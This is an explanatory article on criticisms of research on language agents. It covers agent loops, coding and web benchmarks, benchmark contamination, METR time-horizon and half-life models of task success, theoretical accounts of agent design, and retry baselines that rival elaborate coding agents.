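# Criticisms of research on language agents: theory, evaluation and transfer beyond benchmarks

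## What is a language agent, and how is it tested?

A language agent is a computer system in which a language model repeatedly picks an action, receives the result and picks again until it stops. A language model is a program, like the one behind a chatbot, trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. In an agent, the model's output controls other software, for example to search the web, click on a page, run a command in a terminal or change a flight booking. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, describes an agent as a software system that couples the model's decisions with control logic, stored state and connections to tools.

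Definitions of the term differ. *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the order of the steps and the model fills them in, whereas in an agent the model decides what to do next. *AI agents that matter* (Kapoor, Ströbl and colleagues, 2024) instead treats being an agent as a matter of degree. It considers a system more agentic if its environment is complex, if it needs little supervision, and if the model directs the program instead of running only when the program calls it.

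### The agent loop

Take a small repair in Django, a Python toolkit for building websites. Someone has reported that Django accepts usernames ending in an invisible line break. The cause is a single symbol. Django checks usernames against a pattern that ends in `$`, which in Python matches the end of the text but also the spot just before a final line break. The symbol `\Z` matches only the true end. The repair changes two lines, one in each of two validators, and an agent's run might go like this:

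1. The control program sends the model the bug report, some instructions and a list of tools for searching, reading and editing files and for running commands.
2. The model writes a request to search the code for "UsernameValidator". The control program runs the search and adds the result to the text that the model will receive next.
3. The model asks for the file that the search turned up, and the file's contents come back.
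4. The model writes an edit that replaces `$` with `\Z` in both patterns, and the control program changes the file.
5. The model asks to run a short script that tries a username with a line break at the end. If Django still accepts the name, that output goes back to the model, which tries something else.
6. The model declares the work finished, or the control program halts it at a limit on steps, time or money.

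*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave this loop a compact notation. At step *t*, the agent's context is everything so far, $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, where each *o* is an observation and each *a* an action. A policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$ gives the probability of each possible next action. Because the model draws its output at random from these probabilities, two runs on the same bug can take different routes, and one may fail where the other succeeds. A complete attempt at one task is called a rollout. *ReAct*'s own addition was to let the model write "thoughts" between actions. A thought changes nothing in the outside world, but it joins the context and affects what the model does later.

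The scaffold is everything in the Django run except the model: the prompts, the tools, any memory, and the code that runs the loop and enforces the limits. Some authors call it a harness. Even mundane details of the scaffold can affect how well an agent works. When engineers at Anthropic built a coding agent, they spent more time on the tools than on the main prompt. Their model kept making mistakes with relative file paths after it left the starting folder. Without changing the model, they changed the tool to require full paths, and the mistakes stopped.

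### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks on which researchers compare systems. It also includes an environment in which the agent can act, a grader that checks whether each attempt succeeded, and a score that sums the results. Separate software, called the evaluation harness, runs the agents and records their scores, costs and logs.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the best-known example for coding, *SWE-bench*. They began with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes, from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. They selected those that the projects had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. Then they ran those tests before and after each change and kept only pull requests for which at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294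 tasks, including the Django username repair.

For each task, the system under test receives the text of the issue and the repository (the project's entire code) as it was before the fix. The repository averages 438,000 lines, of which the human programmers edited about 33. The system produces a patch, and the grader applies it and runs two sets of tests that the system has not seen. The tests in the first set failed on the old code and should now pass. For the username task, such a test would submit a name with a trailing line break and check that Django rejects it. The second set, with a median of 51 tests, checks that functions which worked before still work. A task counts as resolved only if every test in both sets passes, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks an older function gets no credit. The score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

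In the original experiments the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. Jimenez and colleagues used a search program to pick out files, pasted them into the prompt and had the model write its patch in one go, so the model was not yet an agent in the sense used here.

Three other benchmarks recur in the debate:

- Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, wrote 466 questions, each with one short correct answer that usually takes web browsing, file reading or calculation to find; people answered 92% correctly and GPT-4 with plugins 15%.
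- Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, built working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-sharing site and a content management system and set 812 tasks on them, of which their best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% and people 78.24%.
- Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, had a second language model play a shop or airline customer, gave the agent a rulebook, and compared the company's database at the end of the conversation with the state it should have reached.

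Benchmarks grade agents in different ways. GAIA's grader compares two short strings of text. WebArena's inspects the website's data for some tasks and uses GPT-4 to judge loosely worded answers. Other benchmarks use human judges. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) distinguishes the transcript of an attempt from its outcome, a distinction that applies to all of these graders. An agent can end a conversation by writing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome that counts is whether the reservation exists in the database.

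An agent's score depends on both the model and the scaffold. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists the two separately, and its GAIA results show that the scaffold's effect can vary between models. GPT-4.1 scored 50.3% in one scaffold and 49.7% in another, though the first run cost $110 and the second $74. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 37.0% in the first scaffold and 64.2% in the second, but the second run also used a high reasoning setting, so the 27-point difference cannot be attributed to the scaffold alone. Computing resources also affect scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, engineers at Anthropic found a gap of 6 percentage points between the set-ups with the most and the least resources.

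### The vocabulary of the dispute

The plainest score is the success rate, the share of tasks, or of rollouts, that the grader marks as solved. Since outcomes vary from run to run, researchers often make several attempts at each task and report one of two further numbers. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, which suits a programmer who can try several patches and keep the one that works. *pass^k*, which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench, is the chance that all *k* succeed. That suits a customer service desk, where every caller expects the right answer. An agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts at a task has a 98% chance of at least one success in three tries and a 42% chance of three out of three. If *c* of *n* recorded attempts at a task succeeded, the estimates, averaged over tasks, are

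$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right], \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right].$$

An average success rate doesn't show how much an agent's reliability varies between tasks. GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks, and its pass^8, the rate at which it succeeded on a task eight times in a row, was about 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so the agent must have solved some tasks almost always and others rarely.

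An *ablation* is an experiment that removes or alters one component to see whether performance depends on it. In the ReAct experiments, Yao and colleagues removed the thoughts from their prompts and kept the actions. This made only a modest difference on at least one test, the fact-checking test Fever, where accuracy fell from 60.9% to 58.9%.

A *holdout* is test material that developers cannot see and so cannot fit their system to, even by accident. Mialon and colleagues published all of GAIA's questions but withheld the answers to 300 of them. *Contamination* means that a benchmark's tasks or answers are in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares it to giving students the exam in advance. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only the ID of the Django repair task, reproduced details of the bug report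 and the corrected pattern.

*Construct validity* is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. It suffers when a model reproduces a memorized repair, because the result is then little evidence that the model can find bugs. *External validity* is the extent to which a result holds outside the conditions that produced it. An agent may repair well-tested open-source Python code without relying on memorized fixes and still fail on a hospital's billing system that has no tests and whose author has retired.

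### From ReAct to the retractions

Language models had used tools before ReAct appeared in October 2022, but that paper combined written reasoning and action in a simple method that needed only a few worked examples in the prompt. Benchmarks soon followed, including WebArena (July 2023), SWE-bench (October 2023), GAIA (November 2023) and τ-bench (June 2024). *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden et al., 2026) lists dozens more for science, office work, phones and desktop computers.

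The first systematic criticism came in July 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton warned that the field was rewarding agents that do well on benchmarks without being useful. They recommended that evaluations control for cost, use proper holdout sets and become easier to reproduce. Researchers began repairing the benchmarks at about the same time. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that had passed a review by software engineers. WebArena was re-released in 2025 with audited tasks and reference answers, and with graders that score the same output the same way every time. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) uses this version for its experiments.

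In 2026, OpenAI found faults in two benchmarks that were meant to fix the problems of earlier ones. In February it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified because of faulty tests and contamination, and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. By then, the pass rate of leading models on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The survey by Yehudai and colleagues, also published in July, still called SWE-bench Verified the de facto benchmark for software agents.

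### What agents can do in late 2026

The agents, meanwhile, got much better. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks them by time horizon, which is the length of task an agent can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time skilled people need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR times experts on most of the tasks and estimates the rest, runs the agent six times on each task, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works.

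METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) estimated the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes. By March 2026, Cotra (2026) was reporting horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The Opus 4.6 estimate was imprecise, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. METR has since added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) summarizes them in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reporting that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The increase from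 50 minutes to 40 hours is nearly fiftyfold in twenty months, although the set of tasks changed during that time.

Agents are weaker on tasks where success can't be checked automatically. In one of METR's new tasks, models had to design evaluations that METR's researchers would find useful. The researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. METR also cautions that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that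 AI can automate all jobs, most of which involve other people, background knowledge and results that no program can score.

Critics make four charges against research on language agents. The first is that researchers have little theory to tell them in advance why one agent succeeds and another fails. The second is that researchers credit gains to an ingenious scaffold when a better model or more attempts may have produced them. The third is that measurement is faulty, because graders reject correct work or accept bad work, tasks are contaminated, and averages hide erratic behaviour. The fourth is that a high score may not carry over to new tasks or to paid work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues from figures published by OpenAI and Google that time horizons on real research work are far shorter than the benchmark trends suggest.

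## Is there a theory that explains why language agents succeed or fail?

Researchers who say that language agents lack a theory mean different things. Some want a formal vocabulary for describing and comparing any agents. Others want a causal account of why a memory or a planning step helps, and on which tasks. The most ambitious want a law that predicts an agent's success rate before anyone runs it. A field can have one of these without the others, as when Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses without knowing what caused them. Research on language agents has many formal descriptions, but its causal accounts cover only a few components on particular kinds of task, and its best-known law works only after someone has measured the agent.

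### Formal descriptions

The usual mathematical description of an agent is the partially observable Markov decision process, which AI researchers used long before language models. It consists of states $S$, actions $A$, observations $O$ and three functions. $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ turns state $s$ into state $s'$, $Z(o \mid s')$ is the probability that the agent then sees $o$, and $R$ gives the reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action.

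In the Django username repair, the state is every file in the repository. An action is a search, an edit or a command, and an observation is the text it returns. The reward is 1 if the patch passes all the hidden tests and 0 otherwise. The process is partially observable because the agent sees only the files it opens and has to act on its context $c_t$ alone.

Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, point out that every agent they examined for tasks that require a series of decisions still fits this scheme. The scheme also defines the best possible agent as the one whose policy earns the highest expected reward, but it doesn't show how close a given language model comes to that ideal. Nobody has written down $T$ and $Z$ for a large software project, and the model did not learn its policy by solving those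 equations.

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) offers a description closer to what programmers build. Its framework, CoALA, describes an agent by its memories, its possible actions and its procedure for choosing among them. These categories come from Soar, a program from the 1980s that imitates human problem-solving with stored if-then rules and several kinds of memory.

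One example is an agent that works as a shop assistant. Its working memory holds the current conversation. Its semantic memory holds facts, such as which items are for sale, and its episodic memory holds past events, such as what each customer bought before. Its procedural memory contains the agent's code and the weights of its language model. Replying to the customer is an external action. There are three kinds of internal action. Retrieval reads from long-term memory, reasoning rewrites working memory, and learning writes to long-term memory. In each decision cycle, the agent proposes one or more actions, may evaluate them, selects one and executes it.

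The framework makes differences between agents easy to see. ReAct proposes one action at a time and never evaluates alternatives. SayCan, a kitchen robot, scores a fixed list of 551 skills and does not reason in words. Tree of Thoughts proposes, evaluates and selects, but its only external action is to submit an answer. The framework also exposed gaps in the research. For example, in 2023 Sumers and colleagues knew of no language agent that learned better ways to search its own memory.

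Some of CoALA's advice to designers is predictive. An elaborate decision procedure should suit one problem well but transfer badly to others, and a larger set of actions should make choosing harder, so designers may do best to allow only the actions the task needs. But the advice isn't quantitative. A designer can't work out from CoALA whether episodic memory would raise the shop assistant's success rate by 20 points or lower it, so no measured result could count against the framework. CoALA's categories also leave room for choice. Wikipedia could be part of an agent's memory or part of its environment, and Sumers and colleagues settle such cases by asking whether the agent alone controls the resource. They compare CoALA's purpose to that of the Markov decision process in reinforcement learning, which gave researchers shared terms, and it succeeds by that standard. In *From Craft to Constitution*,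 Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) describe agent-building as being in a "crisis of craft". They object that CoALA describes agents without offering an architecture that would force them to behave reliably, and they propose one of their own.

Borrowed terms can also mislead. Developers often assign several language models to one task, for example one as programmer and another as tester, and call the result a multi-agent system. Since the 1980s, a branch of computer science has used that term for independent programs that negotiate, compete and share an environment. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2025), a position paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, argues that work on language models has adopted the term without the ideas behind it.

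La Malfa and colleagues also argue that language models lack social intelligence because developers train them to answer users, then script their cooperation through prompts. The models therefore never learn to negotiate or to work out what another agent wants. The group cites a study that attributed 37% of failures in multi-agent systems to poor coordination between agents. People in industry reply that a central program can coordinate the agents, so the models need no social skills.

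The critics also object to the environments used in this research. They reviewed about 110 papers and found that most used text-based worlds that the researchers assumed were deterministic, although the models acting in them are not. Traditional designers started with the environment and assumed little about the agent that would act in it. Defenders answer that most practical tasks don't need open environments, and that better memory and fewer fabrications will remove many of the difficulties.

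On coordination, La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 papers that dealt explicitly with agents acting at their own pace instead of in turn or in lockstep, in a literature that one list puts at more than 1,400 articles. They also think plain English is a poor language for agents to communicate in. "A car is coming" could be information, a warning or an order, whereas agent languages of the 1990s such as KQML marked which was meant. Others reply that ordinary language is good enough and that developers can reduce its cost. La Malfa and colleagues mention one method that cut the volume of text by 28 to 73%, but developers must repeat its expensive optimization for each new task.

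Finally, they looked at more than 60 papers that reported "emergent" behaviour, meaning group behaviour that the members do not show alone. Only a few defined a way to measure it. In the rest, researchers let the agents run and described what looked interesting. This criticism is hard to answer, because without a definition nobody can show that a claim of emergence is false. Observation is still a respectable start, since biologists and economists also began by observing flocks of birds and market crashes.

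The other criticisms explain failure less well. Counts of papers show that developers neglected an older field, but not whether agents perform worse as a result. Going by the 37% figure, nearly two-thirds of the failures had other causes. La Malfa and colleagues report no experiment in which a system built on the older principles beat one built without them.

### Causal accounts

With a causal account, a designer would know which parts to include before testing starts. Liu and colleagues say that designers now rely on "folk intuition, manual design, or even opportunistic chance". There are too many possible designs to search, and fields such as medicine have too little data to search with. They propose copying the structure of cognitive science models and older AI algorithms, whose strengths researchers already understand. They define a *template* as a graph without loops in which each node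 is a language model or a tool and each arrow passes one node's output to another.

Their most persuasive example concerns exploration. A robot must deliver a parcel to an office in an unfamiliar building. One classic algorithm, posterior sampling, picks a plausible guess about which office is right, acts as if the guess were true, and learns from the result, so it tries door after door. Another, information-directed sampling, will take a detour if it learns enough on the way, so it can start by checking the directory in the lobby. Theory and earlier experiments suggest that information-directed sampling should do at least as well as posterior sampling, and often better.

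Arumugam and Griffiths built both algorithms out of language models and had them play a version of Wordle that uses digits instead of letters. The theory about the algorithms correctly predicted which agent would win, and why. The agent based on posterior sampling kept reusing digits already confirmed as correct, while the other spent its early guesses testing all the unknown ones.

However, this was a preliminary test in a single game. The mathematical guarantees for posterior sampling assume that the agent updates its beliefs by the exact rules of probability, but the language-model version replaces those beliefs with a written summary. The guarantees therefore don't automatically apply to it, and each new pairing of template and task needs its own experiment. Liu and colleagues' survey mostly collects successes. It doesn't count the templates that looked promising but failed, so it can't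 show how often the method works.

A few results explain one component of an agent completely. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that hosts a guessing game but keeps nothing between turns except the visible conversation. Suppose the board reads "_ a _ e" and the player guesses K. The agent should say yes if the secret word is "cake" and no if it is "lane". But the visible conversation is the same in both cases, so the agent is equally likely to say yes in both and can't always answer correctly. It must either reveal the word in the conversation or risk contradicting itself.

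The proof assumes that the host could have picked either word, since a model that always picked "cake" would be consistent. To test the prediction, Baldelli and colleagues stopped games partway, copied the conversation into separate branches, and asked in each branch whether a different candidate was the secret. Ordinary chat models and agents with retrieval-based memory failed regardless of size. Agents with a private notepad that carried over from turn to turn did far better. The same problem affects a model that plays a patient with a hidden illness so that a medical student can practise diagnosis.

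Critics ask for this kind of explanation, which identifies the missing part, the tasks that need it and the reason a larger model won't help. But its scope is narrow, since tasks such as repairing Django don't require the agent to invent and keep a secret.

In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a broader theorem that any sufficiently general agent must contain an approximate model of its environment, which can be recovered from the agent's choices. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent always sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. The agent must also accept goals made of up to *n* successive parts and achieve each with a probability at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best achievable. The recovered model estimates $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads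 to state $s'$. The estimates become more accurate as the agent handles longer goals and as $\delta$ shrinks.

The proof shows how to estimate a probability from an agent's choices between goals. Suppose an outsider wants to know how often a lever opens a door. The outsider lets the agent choose between two goals: pull the lever *n* times and have the door open at most *k* times, or pull it *n* times and have it open more than *k* times. A competent agent pursues the likelier goal, and its first move shows which one it chose. The outsider raises *k* until the agent switches goals. The value of *k* at the switch is roughly the typical number of openings implied by the agent's behaviour, and dividing it by *n* gives the estimated probability.

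The theorem contradicts the idea that an agent could become very general through reflexes alone, without even implicit knowledge of how its world works. It is less informative about the agents people build. A coding agent, for example, does not see the whole state, and its developers have tested it on some goals but not on every combination of them. Richens and colleagues also showed that the conclusion fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. The theorem also doesn't show whether an agent uses its implicit model to make decisions, or which training method or scaffold would produce such a model.

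Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has made the best-known causal claim about a component of language agents. Kambhampati argued in 2024 that language models can't reliably plan or check their own plans, because they produce likely text and do not work through the consequences of each action. Since the models are good at suggesting candidate plans, Kambhampati recommended connecting them to an external verifier, a program that tests each plan against the rules and returns any errors to the model until a plan passes. If the verifier is sound, every plan it accepts is correct, even if the model is poor.

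Much of the evidence came from Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a planner restacks blocks one at a time. Kambhampati's group also wrote a disguised version that kept the logic but replaced the names of the actions and objects with unrelated words. Models that solved many ordinary puzzles solved fewer than 5% of the disguised ones, which suggested that they were relying on familiar wording. In September 2024 the group tested OpenAI's o1-preview, which was trained to reason at length before answering. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but still did badly on puzzles that needed long plans. In 2025 Augusto Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard competition problems as LAMA, an established planning program. Disguising the problems still lowered GPT-5's score, but by less than it had lowered the scores of earlier models.

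The claim that language models can't plan has therefore become harder to defend. Some agents even use a language model to check for errors, with useful results. Liu and colleagues describe a planner made of six language-model modules, one of which watches for errors, and it does well on planning benchmarks. The claim about guarantees still holds, because a planner that is usually right gives no proof that a particular plan is right. La Malfa and colleagues recommend the same division of labour, in which language models extract the problem from messy instructions and formal planners solve it.

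Agents in 2026 constantly rely on external checks, as the Django agent does when it runs a script after its edit. METR's results of November 2026 also fit the argument, since agents did far better where a program could score the work than where people had to judge it. But automatic scoring also makes tasks easier to train on, so the results can't separate the benefit of having a verifier during the attempt from the benefit of having one during training.

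### From compounding errors to a half-life

The value of checking shows up clearly in a simple argument that critics often use to show that long tasks are hopeless. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, popularized a version of it for the successive words of a model's answer. Suppose that a task takes *n* steps, that the agent gets each step right with probability *p* regardless of how the others went, and that one wrong step ruins the task. Then

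$$P(\text{success}) = p^n.$$

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of finishing 70 steps without an error ($0.99^{70} \approx 0.50$), and about a 25% chance of finishing 140.

Now let the agent catch and repair 90% of its errors. It still makes a mistake on 1% of steps, but only a tenth of those mistakes are fatal, and $0.999^{70} \approx 0.93$. In general, with an error rate *e* and a share *c* of errors caught,

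$$P(\text{success}) = \bigl(1 - e(1-c)\bigr)^n,$$

and the chance of success falls to one half at about $0.69 / \bigl(e(1-c)\bigr)$ steps. That is 69 steps without any repair and 693 with it. Most of the pessimism comes from the assumption that errors are fatal. For a program that can rerun its tests and undo an edit the assumption is usually false, though it holds for an agent that has just emailed the wrong customer.

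The predicted success rate also depends on the assumption that every task carries the same risk. Suppose the agent never errs on half of all tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half. The average error rate is still 1%, but at 140 steps the agent succeeds on 53% of tasks instead of 24%, because it always completes the tasks on which it never errs.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, gave the argument a form that data could test. Ord replaced the number of steps with *t*, the time a skilled person needs for the task, and proposed that an agent runs the same risk of failure in each minute of it. Its success rate then declines like the radioactivity of a decaying substance:

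$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

Here *h* is the agent's half-life, which METR calls the 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

In this model, the 50% horizon $h$ also determines the horizon at every other success rate. Setting $2^{-t/h} = 0.8$ gives $t = h \log_2(1/0.8) \approx 0.32h$, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. Likewise, the 90% horizon should be about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Horizons were doubling every seven months at the time, so Ord estimated that agents would reach 99% reliability at a given task length about four years after first reaching 50%.

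When Ord wrote, METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at 15 minutes. The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which was within the margin of error. Ord judged that the model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. Ord suggested that, if the model is right, long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. People seemed to follow a different curve. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which under a constant risk implies 6% at 12 hours, but they actually succeeded on more than 20% of tasks of that length.

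Later analysis went against the constant risk. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which statisticians use for lifetimes when the risk of failure can change. In terms of the half-life it reads

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}.$$

With $k = 1$ this is Ord's model. With $k$ below 1, an agent becomes less likely to fail in the next minute the longer it has survived. Hamilton found $k$ below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. At $k = 0.6$, each doubling of the time survived cuts the risk per minute by about a quarter.

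In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted the correction and gave about 0.6 as the typical value for agents. The formulas imply the following success rates for agents and people who share the same 50% horizon:

| Length of task | Constant risk (*k* = 1) | Typical agent (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the horizon | 84% | 74% | 66% |
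| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Eight times the horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

So the original model underestimated success on long tasks and overestimated it on short ones. The rule that the 80% horizon is a third of the 50% horizon therefore overestimates the 80% horizon. The ratio is 0.15 at $k = 0.6$, and it was about a fifth across the models in METR's original data.

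For newer agents, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon depends heavily on how the analyst fits the curve. By METR's standard method, Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of little more than one hour, about a tenth of its 12-hour 50% horizon. The method assumes that an agent almost never fails very short tasks, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell to nine hours even though its record was now strictly better. These changes brought the ratio close to a quarter.

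The data also cannot settle which curve is right. METR's curve has the form $S(t) = 1/\bigl(1 + (t/h)^{\beta}\bigr)$, where $\beta$ sets the steepness. Hamilton found that this curve fitted seven models better and the Weibull curve fitted another seven better. When METR's analysts hid groups of related tasks and predicted the results, the most accurate predictions came from a version of METR's curve with the same steepness for every agent. That result partly supports Ord's idea. One number per agent seems to be enough if all agents share a curve, but the curve is not that of radioactive decay.

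A falling risk is harder to interpret. Hamilton suggested that people are better than AI at correcting errors once they have understood a task. But METR's data record only whether each attempt succeeded on tasks of different lengths, not when an agent went wrong, and longer tasks also tend to be harder. Ord had warned in 2025 that mixing easy and hard tasks could make the risk appear to fall even if it were constant within each task, as in the example of the two halves.

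Evidence from METR suggests that GPT-5's success depends a good deal on which task it gets, and much less on luck during the attempt. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had a 50% chance of success, it would have succeeded in all six attempts on only about one task in 64. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an online reanalysis, allows for such differences between tasks by giving each its own difficulty, which depends only partly on how long the task takes humans.

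All of these curves also require a value for *h*. Given an agent's results on a few hundred tasks, they estimate how it will do on similar tasks of other lengths. They can't predict the horizon for a model and scaffold that nobody has run, which is what a designer would most like to know.

### Does engineering need a theory?

Many engineers aren't troubled by the lack of a theory. They expect one to follow once there are enough working agents to study, such as those that repair software. Steam engines also came before the theory that explained them. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, and Sadi Carnot's analysis of how much work heat can do came in 1824.

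A stronger reply is that theories of agent design are not worth developing, even in the long run. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in the 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that methods which exploit growing computing power have repeatedly beaten systems built on human insight into a problem. The history of agents offers some support. Sumers and colleagues attribute the decline of architectures like Soar partly to the many rules that people had to write for them, which language models now learn from text. Models have also begun to take over the work of scaffolds. Liu and colleagues, who want designers to borrow more structure, acknowledge that researchers devised many schemes for splitting a problem into parts before models learned to reason at length, and that newer models often split problems unaided. A theory of why those schemes helped would therefore have explained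 a component that agents often no longer need.

Scale does not solve every problem, though. A larger model still can't host Hangman without somewhere to store the word. Liu and colleagues add that scaling neural networks has itself relied on a few human designs, such as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Hamilton found that more powerful models had a lower overall risk of failure but showed no trend in *k*, the number that describes how the risk changes during a task. There is little data on weaker models, so this result may not hold up.

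The case for theory is strongest where trial and error would take too many trials. A developer who needs an agent to succeed half the time can run it and count, but one who needs 99% success has to rely on a curve. According to Ord, the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon (the length of task an agent completes 99% of the time) at a twentieth of what METR's curve gives. Testing could in principle decide between the two, but Hamilton estimates that for failure rates around one in ten thousand, it would take more than 10,000 tasks, preferably unrelated to one another. METR's suite has about 230.

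## Do agent designs cause the gains credited to them?

Researchers who can't predict a component's effect have to test it, but most experiments on agents change several things at once. A team introducing a new agent usually combines its design with a recent model, a rewritten prompt, better tools and a bigger budget, then compares its score with that of an older agent that had none of these. If the new agent's success rate is 15 percentage points higher, the comparison can't show how much of the gain, if any, came from the design.

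The budget is the easiest of these factors to overlook. Suppose that a model solves a coding problem on 60% of independent tries and that a test program recognises a correct solution. A loop that simply tries again, up to five times, fails only if every try fails, so its chance of success is

$$1 - 0.4^5 \approx 0.99.$$

The loop stops at the first success, so it needs only about 1.65 tries on average. Suppose the model also writes a paragraph about its mistake before each new try. The agent would score 99% even if the paragraphs did nothing, and a comparison with a single try would show a gain of 39 points from "self-reflection".

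The example depends on having a reliable check and independent tries. Without a check, an agent can only choose among its answers, for instance by majority vote. If five independent answers to a yes-or-no question each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 68% of the time. Tries at the same task are also seldom independent. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of METR's tasks near its time horizon, and retrying those tasks would have gained little. So nobody can calculate in advance how much of a published gain comes from extra tries, and researchers have to run a simple baseline that also gets them.

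### Plain retries against elaborate coding agents

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, ran such baselines on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems that developers were using to rank coding agents. Each problem comes with a few example tests that the agent may run, while hidden tests decide the score. The team also re-ran three published agents. Reflexion has the model write down why its code failed before it tries again. LDB runs the faulty program piece by piece and shows the model the intermediate values. LATS searches a tree of alternative programs.

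Against these they set three loops with no such machinery. "Retry" called GPT-4 up to five times, until its code passed the example tests. "Warming" did the same but gradually raised the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. "Escalation" began with a cheap model and moved to a more expensive one after each failure. The results are averages over five runs, at the prices of April 2024:

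| System | Accuracy | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one try | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 |
| Escalation (four models) | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| LDB (GPT-3.5) | 80.2% | $0.63 |

Warming matched the best agent's accuracy at less than half the cost. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming, and neither LATS nor Reflexion was more accurate than a single call to GPT-4. Escalation was far cheaper than any GPT-4 system but less accurate than GPT-4 alone, because code from the cheap models sometimes passed the example tests, which ended the retries, and then failed the hidden tests.

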